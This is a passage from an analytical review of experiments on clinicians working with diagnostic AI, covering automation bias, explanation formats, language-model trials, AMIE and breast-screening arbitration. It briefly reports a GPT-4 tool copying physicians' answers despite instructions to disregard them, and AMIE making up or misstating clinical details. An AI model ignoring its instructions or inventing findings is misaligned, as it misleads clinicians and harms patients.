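For a screening programme or a clinic, the number and type of wrong calls matter more than this score. An AI can score better than a clinician by giving more accurate probabilities, without making fewer wrong calls at the threshold where someone has to act. The comparison also does not show how much of the clinicians' worse performance came from missed cases and how much from false alarms.

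### When the AI gives wrong advice

In an older line of experiments, researchers deliberately give clinicians bad advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong, but concludes that evidence of this kind cannot establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

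This can be reconciled with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight, because a clinician who underweights the AI still moves towards its suggestions, and any movement towards a wrong suggestion does harm. Even an ideal reader would sometimes accept a wrong suggestion from a usually reliable AI, so poor performance on wrong suggestions alone does not prove automation bias. A fair test would also count the errors clinicians make by ignoring correct suggestions.

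One possible remedy is for the AI to withhold predictions likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested this on 259 clinicians, mostly hospital doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray and laboratory results, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

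Every clinician began with three cases without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all of the AI's predictions or a version that hid the misleading ones and displayed a notice that the model was deferring to the clinician. The results below cover only the predictions chosen for hiding, about 90% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
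|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions increased both unnecessary and missed treatment. Hiding these predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment, so a larger share of the remaining errors affected patients who needed treatment. In respiratory failure, missed treatment may be the more dangerous error.

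The clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the condition whose prediction was hidden. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by only two among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more doctors, and the experiment was too small to separate these explanations.

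The partial recovery is uncertain. The researchers tested each AI group against the unaided cases but did not report a test comparing the two AI groups, and the five-point difference between them is small relative to the margins of error. They also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A working system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would hide more correct ones and show more wrong ones.

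### Explanations that help clinicians reject bad advice

Explaining an AI's answers might help clinicians tell when it is wrong, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 experiments with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

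The form of the explanation may account for some of this disagreement. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model several generations behind current ones, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

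The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was also 5.0 points higher with the single diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but either of those gains could be due to chance.

The formats differed most when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step argument adopted its wrong diagnosis in 30% of assessments, about as often as those who saw a bare answer. Those who saw a list adopted a wrong first suggestion in 63% of assessments when the accompanying explanation was correct and in 80% when it was not. This is surprising because doctors learn to list alternative diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a radiologist chooses from it and stops looking for a sixth. With a single line of argument, she can check the steps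 and think of alternatives when one seems wrong.

More accurate advice could explain part of the benefit of the step-by-step format. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it argued step by step, 75% when it gave a single answer and 65% when it ranked a list, counting only the first item. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for the step-by-step format after adjusting statistically for this difference. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That analysis excluded many of the cases where the advice could make a difference, so it does not settle whether the format itself helped.

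The evidence on rejecting bad advice also comes from very few cases. In the step-by-step format, GPT-4 was 80% accurate over 20 cases, so it made only four errors. The 30% figure describes how 23 radiologists responded to those four errors, and different errors could produce a different figure. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, as the AI did in the settings that Khosravi and Huo examined.

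Explanations shown on the image have a similar weakness. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 student and qualified radiographers a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI's reading of an arm or hand X-ray, followed by the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students read abnormal X-rays.

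### Knowing that the first reader was an AI

Clinicians may judge the same finding differently depending on whether they think a person or an AI made it. Two experiments in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. Whether this scepticism is useful depends on how often the advice they reject is wrong.

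Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this in mammography. They used scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had a total of 95 cancers. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each scan first and marked suspicious areas with boxes. One of four other radiologists then reviewed the scan and boxes, and could keep the boxes, dismiss them or add new ones. The researchers randomly varied whether the first reader was an AI or a human, and whether they told the second reader which. All boxes looked the same, so a second reader who wasn't told could not easily guess who had drawn them.

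The study recorded 1,760 paired readings, counting each breast separately. Combining both kinds of first reader, the results give all four of the reviewer rates used in the decision model:

- The second readers dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%).
- They dismissed 13 of 316 correct marks (4%).
- They found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%).
- They added 55 false alarms to 998 breasts that the first reader had correctly cleared (6%).

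They were therefore about nine times as likely to recover a missed cancer as to dismiss a correct mark. At this level of first-reader sensitivity, review finds more cancers than it loses if that ratio is above about six.

The second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked and none that a human colleague had marked. This largely explains why final sensitivity was 85.2% after an AI first reading and 90.7% after a human one, even though the AI and the radiologists had almost equal sensitivity on the first reading (83.6% and 84.3%). If the second readers had kept those 13 marks, final sensitivity after an AI first reading would have been about 92%.

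Their scepticism was more useful against false alarms. The AI raised many more of these than the radiologists did, with a specificity of 71.5% compared with 84.5%, and review increased the final specificity to 79.5%. When the first reading was equally right or equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Even so, overall accuracy was lower with the AI first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the second readers started from a worse set of marks. (The paper's abstract presents the final results after an AI first reading as if they were the AI's own.)

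The second readers became more critical when they were told who had read first. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. They did not seem to miss more cancers as a result. Of the 13 marks they wrongly dismissed, seven came from readings where they knew and six from readings where they did not, though these numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

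The second readers also corrected some kinds of AI error much more often than others. They dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms on large calcifications and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Their review therefore reduced the number of false alarms but left a higher proportion of the kind that most resembled cancer.

The experiment tested one AI at one threshold, which the researchers had set to match the radiologists' sensitivity. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and might have given the second readers less reason for distrust. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

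### Warnings and training

Clinicians in several of these experiments made mistakes even after the researchers had told them about the AI's limits. Agarwal and colleagues gave the radiologists performance figures, 50 example patients with the AI's output, and questions they had to answer correctly before starting. The second readers in the mammography experiment had a 30-minute practice session and a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

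These experiments do not show that the information was useless, because every participant had it. There is little direct evidence on warnings. Jackson and colleagues found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, but showing them its performance figures increased their trust. Prior knowledge of AI did not affect performance in one study and harmed it in another.

A radiologist who gets only a general warning that an AI is wrong in one case out of ten still does not know which case it is. If she becomes more suspicious of every result, she will reject more correct findings along with the wrong ones. Information about the mammography AI's known failures was more useful because those failures followed a pattern. A radiologist can learn that the AI often mistakes harmless calcifications for cancer, and she can recognise a calcification when she sees one.

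Displaying the AI's confidence gives clinicians information about the individual case. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, this improved clinicians' performance overall but reduced it when the AI's confidence was very high, perhaps because they stopped checking. The results were almost the opposite in the chest X-ray experiment, where clinicians performed best when the AI's confidence was high and worst when it was low. One difference between the experiments may be how often the AI's high-confidence findings were correct.

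### How laboratory conditions affect the results

Researchers add diseased cases to their test sets because a representative sample would contain too few. In the mammography experiment, 39% of the women had cancer, compared with about 0.6% in the target screening population. Readers who see cancer that often may become more vigilant and call more scans suspicious. When Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues reweighted their results to a prevalence of 0.6%, readers recalled women in 16.8% of readings that followed a human first reading and 20.8% of those that followed an AI one. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a recall rate of 2.0% for ordinary double reading in a large Swedish trial. Reweighting cannot correct for any change in how people read, and these readers lacked the earlier mammograms that normally help them dismiss harmless findings.

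The comparison between AI-first and human-first readings is more reliable, because the same radiologists read under both conditions with the same mix of cases. But it holds for ordinary screening only if the test's unusually high proportion of cancers affects their response to both kinds of first reader equally. A radiologist might dismiss an AI's marks more readily after a hundred false alarms in a row than in a test where many marks turn out to be cancer.

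The average result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose correct advice raises clinicians' accuracy by five percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 12. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, clinicians gain 3.3 points overall. If it is wrong in 30%, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the gain disappears, even though clinicians respond to the advice in the same way. An experiment with an artificial error rate can therefore show how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but not whether the AI would help them in practice.

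Clinicians may also check an AI more carefully after catching it making frequent mistakes. The AI that Rainey and colleagues used was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, although it had performed well on its original test images, and participants' trust in it fell during the experiment. In a hospital, where errors are rarer and feedback may take months or never arrive, clinicians could become less careful than they were in the laboratory. Twelve of the 45 experiments that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used simulated AI, whose errors the researchers chose. Those experiments would underestimate the harm if the errors were easier to spot than real ones, and overestimate it if they were harder to spot.

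Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the absence of real consequences mattered by offering some radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy. The bonus made no significant difference, and participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same scans for patient care. This suggests that they were making an effort, but a bonus is a weak substitute for the prospect of harming someone or being sued. For instance, fear of a lawsuit over a missed cancer might make a radiologist less willing to dismiss an AI's mark, which would catch some additional cancers but also let through more false alarms.

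The choice of cases can also make human review look less useful than it is. All the patients in the chest X-ray experiment were new, so the radiologists lacked earlier images, one of the main sources of information that would have set their reading apart from the AI's. Only two of the 45 experiments in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings, where clinicians can look up earlier scans, call the referring doctor or ask for another test.

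## Trials comparing physicians, language models and the two together

Imaging AI answers a narrow question about one image, whereas a large language model can use a whole written case, including the patient's history, examination findings and test results, to propose diagnoses and further tests. Researchers can therefore give a physician and a model the same case and answer sheet, and compare each alone with the two working together.

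### GPT-4 and 50 physicians

In the best-known comparison, from late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

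The researchers wrote the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone. They refined the wording beforehand, used it unchanged for all six cases and gave the model no worked examples. They ran each case three times in separate sessions, and graders marked the answers together with the physicians' without knowing which were which. The physicians who had GPT-4 used an ordinary chat window and wrote their own prompts. Differences in prompting may therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it.

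The score also measured more than diagnosis. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for naming three plausible diagnoses and listing the findings for and against each, with only two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. A model can earn most of the points by writing out all the evidence, while a physician who recognises the disease at once may see little reason to list the findings against two alternatives.

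Six cases is also a very small sample. GPT-4's 92% comes from 18 answers, and Goh and colleagues estimated its lead over the physicians without AI at 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, later gave the same cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. It scored 97%, but in their analysis even its lead over the physicians who had used GPT-4 could be due to chance.

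### Building the prompt into the software

Goh and colleagues suggested either training physicians to write better prompts or building the prompts into the software. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried the second option between December 2024 and January 2025. They used the same six cases and scoring with a different group of 70 physicians, and customised GPT-4 using only written instructions.

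The physician pasted in the full case, and the model returned five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It also produced a table that compared its reasoning with the physician's, marked where the two differed and criticised each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers, pasted them in with the case and then decided whether to revise them.

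Physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion before they answered and 82% when it did so after their first answer, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 75% is the average score for the first answers of the 43 physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so their improvement to 82% includes anything they would have gained from looking at the case again. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, closer to the median), which was not significantly different from the physicians who used it. The 87% comes from only 30 answers, so the AI alone could still be several points better or worse than physicians using it.

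The second trial most likely found a benefit when the first did not because every physician in it received an analysis of the whole case, in much the same form as the answer sheet. In the first trial, the help each physician got depended on what they asked. A better model probably does not explain the difference, since GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% in the first trial and 89.5% in the second, and the physicians without AI scored about the same in both. The comparison table may have mattered less than the analysis, because it was optional for the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first, and they did at least as well as the others.

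However, neither trial tested these features separately, and their participants differed. In the second trial, 39% of participants used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first.

The order of the two opinions made no clear difference to the overall score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16) than those who gave their own opinion first. One reason may be that the AI copied the physicians who went first, even though it had been instructed to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first and in 3% when the AI had. Software could keep the AI's opinion independent by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answers.

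Among the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Scores improved on average, but in some cases the AI led a physician away from a better answer.

### Wrong suggestions, shown and hidden

Measuring how often physicians copy an AI's mistakes requires knowing how often they would have made the same mistakes without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations that 13 Spanish family physicians held with simulated patients in spring 2025. An assistant built on GPT-4o produced suggestions from the conversation in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only 140, chosen at random. The other 120 can be used to estimate how often physicians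 make the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 75% of consultations when the physician could see the assistant's suggestions and 65% when they could not. Physicians could not consult reference sources in either condition, so the benefit over ordinary practice may be smaller. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

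When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations in which the physician could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 in which they could not. The matches in the second group presumably occurred because the same symptoms misled both the physicians and the AI, so only the difference between the two rates can be automation bias caused by showing the suggestion. The study's adjusted estimate of that difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 37, so the true difference could be zero.

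Their figures also allow the same comparison for correct suggestions, if every other consultation counts as one in which the AI was right.

| AI's leading suggestion | Physician agreed, suggestion shown | Physician agreed, suggestion hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |

Seeing the AI's suggestion increased physicians' agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. These physicians may have benefited mainly because the AI was right more often than wrong, and only a little from their own ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

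Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. But they ranked the cases by how well the unaided physicians had done, so a case in which those physicians did badly by chance would count as hard and then seem to show a large benefit from AI.

Researchers can also exclude coincidental agreement by recording the physician's own answer first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians working in dermatology who answered 736 multiple-choice questions between them. An assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, a 2025 model, then showed its answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant alone was right on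 about 88% of the 192 questions for which the researchers report its accuracy, so the physicians probably still did worse than the assistant.

These physicians did distinguish good advice from bad. They changed to the correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and abandoned the correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were right and the AI was wrong.

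The citations seem to have strongly influenced whether physicians abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Physicians did so in two of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, and in 15 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Checking citations is sensible, because supported answers were right far more often than unsupported ones, but it fails when a source appears to support a wrong answer. The physicians may also have judged a citation more favourably because they already found the answer convincing, although the researchers had asked them to judge the two separately.

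The most direct way to test the effect of wrong advice is to plant errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this with physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and they could choose whether to consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group given flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic scores. No group worked without access to AI, so the difference in scores combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

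A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy with 72 physicians, using ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that were deliberately wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from the scores of three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. Unlike a general warning, the rating marked particular recommendations as doubtful, but the trial tested it together with the general accuracy figure, which may have contributed to the difference.

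### Language models on real patients

Most of these experiments used cases that researchers had written or edited. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1, another model from 2024, on the health records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the text available at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from AI. The table shows how often the model's and each physician's lists included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

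| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest when the least information was available. In the critique *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that this advantage was no longer statistically significant by the time of hospital admission. allenlimd also notes that the study's other five experiments compared the model with physicians' scores from earlier publications, which makes the differences in those experiments harder to interpret.

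The two physicians in the emergency comparison were not treating the patients and did not see o1's list. The study therefore compared the model with physicians reading a record, but did not test whether a physician's review would have improved the model's diagnoses. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview did not identify significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses (those that are dangerous to overlook) than physicians did, so an AI that does better on average may not be better at catching the most dangerous diseases.

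A model working from a record also doesn't have to question the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which does this by text. Between April and November 2025, a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro interviewed 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

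The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses for 90% of patients and in its top three for 75%. Graders who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', but judged the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's summary before the appointment, so the study did not compare AMIE with unaided clinicians. It also excluded emergencies, mental health problems and patients known to be pregnant.

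Developers have released stronger models since all these experiments, so the scores for AI alone probably understate how well current systems would do. The effect on human-AI teams is harder to predict, because better advice helps only if physicians recognise when to follow it.

### Physicians reviewing the AI's consultations

Google also tested human review directly in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). A version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.0 Flash interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. It wrote a note with its proposed diagnosis and plan and drafted a message to the patient, but could not give the patient a diagnosis itself. An experienced physician later reviewed and edited the note and message, then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, a group of less experienced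 physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as the AI. The reviewers did not know whether a person or the AI had conducted each interview.

Independent physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after editing. The reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. The edits improved the less experienced physicians' diagnoses in 20% of scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 17%. The four-rate model would predict this pattern, because the AI's diagnoses were better than the other two groups' before editing.

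Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of diagnoses or treatment plans after editing, but the experiment probably understates what review can achieve. The reviewers could not question or examine the patient, and several said in interviews that they wanted more ways to make contact or escalate care. Many of their edits shortened the AI's long notes, sometimes by removing the reasons for the diagnosis, and the raters may have preferred the fuller version.

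Reviewers reliably corrected details that the AI had made up or misstated. Such errors can be dangerous. In one scenario the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, but the AI overlooked it and used its supposed absence as a reason to consider gallbladder inflammation less likely. Review also took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, so it may be worthwhile for a clinic short of physicians even if it rarely improves the diagnosis.

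### The argument that human review will make care worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, they say, physicians who check its work will introduce more errors than they remove. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030.

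Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises pooled evidence on combining humans with AI. A 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that combining the two improved results where humans were better than the AI, but did worse than AI alone where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review limited to language models, concluded more cautiously that teams did not always outperform AI alone and that the evidence was highly uncertain.

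Most of the 106 experiments may have little to do with medicine. Sorting experiments by whether the humans or the AI did better also exaggerates the pattern, because an AI that scored higher than the humans partly by luck will also tend to look better than the team. Even so, the pattern agrees with the results of Goh and colleagues, the chest X-ray and melanoma experiments, and the edits to AMIE's diagnoses. The trials by Everett and colleagues and by Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between the team and AI alone, but both were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

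Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons why review might fail. The first is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even when it is known to be more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject, is strongest among experts, and would make reviewers reject more correct diagnoses. The second is deskilling, in which physicians who rely on AI lose the ability to do the task themselves and so to notice the AI's mistakes. They would then catch fewer of the diagnoses it missed.

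Under the four-rate model, a reviewer of an AI that finds 99% of cases will lower sensitivity unless she is at least 99 times as likely to recover a missed case as to reject a correct alarm. She can still improve on even a very good system if she intervenes only when she has strong evidence that the AI lacks. It is an open question whether physicians can learn that restraint or software can encourage it.

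The essay is also selective about which studies it counts. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the essay relies on the 2023 trial of GPT-4, which is older than most of the systems discussed here. This is defensible, because if an old model beats physicians, its successors probably will too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about newer ones.

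That defence is weaker for the claim about teams, because a team's performance depends on how physicians use the AI as well as on how good the AI is. Everett and colleagues found a clear benefit with a customised version of essentially the same model, apparently because they changed how physicians worked with it.

Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they say AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. This is in tension with the chest X-ray experiments, in which AI alone did better than radiologists assisted by it. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

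### What written cases and average scores leave out

Critics reply that the trials start after much of a physician's work is done. A commenter on a post by Prasad, a physician who finds the essay's central claim plausible, argues that in nearly every study where a model wins, a human expert has already gathered the facts, checked them and assembled them into a coherent case. A physician has little to add at that point, but in a clinic she may be the only one who notices that a diagnosis copied from an old record is wrong, or that the patient has left out a symptom.

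This objection applies strongly to the trials that used six finished cases. It applies less to AMIE, which questioned real patients, and to the Spanish study, where the AI heard only the conversation between physician and patient. But in the Spanish study a physician chose the questions, and AMIE could not examine anyone. A physician who feels a rigid abdomen has evidence that a text-based model lacks. In the framework of Amin and colleagues, such evidence lowers the overlap between human and AI and strengthens the case for combining them. A fair test would let the AI gather its own information from patients and unedited records, and let the reviewing physician examine the patient.

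A correct diagnosis is also only a step towards better health. Ranji argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that doing better on measurable tasks often does not improve outcomes. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where support from a language model improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The trial tested physicians using AI rather than AI alone, so it does not directly contradict the essay, but it shows why diagnostic scores are not enough to determine which arrangement is better for patients.

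Another objection is that averages can hide the errors that review is meant to catch. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 patients, and five of those 50 have a dangerous disease. A reviewer corrects three of the five but misdiagnoses 20 other patients with minor complaints. Total errors rise from 50 to 67, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.3%, but dangerous errors fall from five to two. Many patients would prefer the reviewed service, even though the AI alone is more accurate.

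The existing trials are too small to show whether review works this way. A problem that affects one patient in 100 has about a 6% chance of appearing in a set of six cases and a 53% chance of appearing among 76 patients. Reviewers can also introduce dangerous errors, and none of these trials counted both the errors reviewers prevented and those they caused. The objection is a good reason to collect better evidence before removing review, but it does not show that review prevents serious harm.

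According to Advisory Board (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians both say that AI must stay in a "supportive role" to maximise benefit and minimise harm. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that physicians "have to be in the loop". He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. The claim that keeping physicians in the loop is safer needs the same evidence as the opposite claim, and the trials so far give it limited support.

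There are also reasons for human authority other than accuracy. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes a professional framework under which physicians remain responsible for weighing competing risks against each patient's circumstances and preferences. The choice between a treatment that may prolong life and one with fewer side effects depends on what the patient values, so a grader could not mark one answer as correct. But a physician could help with that choice without rechecking the diagnosis behind it. She could also investigate complaints and audit a sample of the AI's results. Emanuel and colleagues' argument is strongest against routine checking of individual diagnoses and much weaker against these other kinds of human responsibility.

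## Breast screening studies in which AI replaces a human reader

The trials of language models were too small for researchers to count the dangerous errors that human review prevents or introduces. Researchers can count both in breast screening studies, because they follow tens of thousands of women for years and eventually learn which of the women sent home had cancer. Screening programmes also already employ people to settle disputed scans.

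### Double reading and arbitration

The UK programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years, and two people, usually radiologists or specially trained radiographers, read each one. Services differ in which scans they send to arbitration. Some send only scans on which the readers disagree, and recall a woman straight away if both readers flag hers. Others arbitrate every scan that either reader flags.

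Under both rules, arbitration can cancel a recall but cannot create one, because the arbitrators never see a scan that both readers cleared. In the four-rate model, they can reject both false and correct alarms but cannot recover cases that both readers missed. In Norway, any suspicion from either radiologist leads to a consensus meeting, and most examinations discussed there do not lead to a recall. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, report that about 89,000 examinations were discussed at these meetings and about 33,000 women were recalled.

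When an AI replaces one of the two readers, arbitration stays in place, but different scans reach it. The effect on patients therefore depends on what the arbitrators do with the scans the AI flags.

### Replacing the second reader

Most earlier studies had to simulate the arbitrators' decisions. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) asked 22 qualified readers to arbitrate, using the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. One arm of the study used both human readers' original decisions. In the other, an AI made by Google replaced the second reader. One centre arbitrates only disagreements and the other arbitrates every flagged scan, and the study kept each centre's rule.

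Across the two arms, the readers worked in pairs and settled 8,732 cases, 93% of which involved healthy women. They saw the mammogram, any mammogram from the previous round, the human readers' opinions and, in the AI arm, boxes around the areas the AI had flagged as suspicious.

During 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include the next screening round, 723 women were diagnosed with cancer. The original screening found 352 of these cancers, 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were found at the next screen. The original screening missed the last two groups, so a sensitivity of about 50% is normal in this study. The table converts the percentages that Warren and colleagues report into numbers of women recalled.

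| Women recalled | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round cancer (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Any cancer (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| No cancer (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

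"Before arbitration" means that at least one of the two readers flagged the woman. In the AI arm, that reader could be the human or the AI, so these figures do not describe the AI alone.

In the AI arm, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% but lowered sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%. It prevented the recall of about 3,860 healthy women and 117 women with cancer, or one woman with cancer for every 33 healthy women. With two human readers, arbitration prevented the recall of about 2,330 healthy women and 56 women with cancer, or one for every 42.

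Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the two human readers had. After arbitration, the difference was only nine, which could easily be due to chance. The AI arm also recalled slightly fewer healthy women (about 135 fewer). Replacing the second reader therefore did no measurable harm, but arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's gain in earlier detection.

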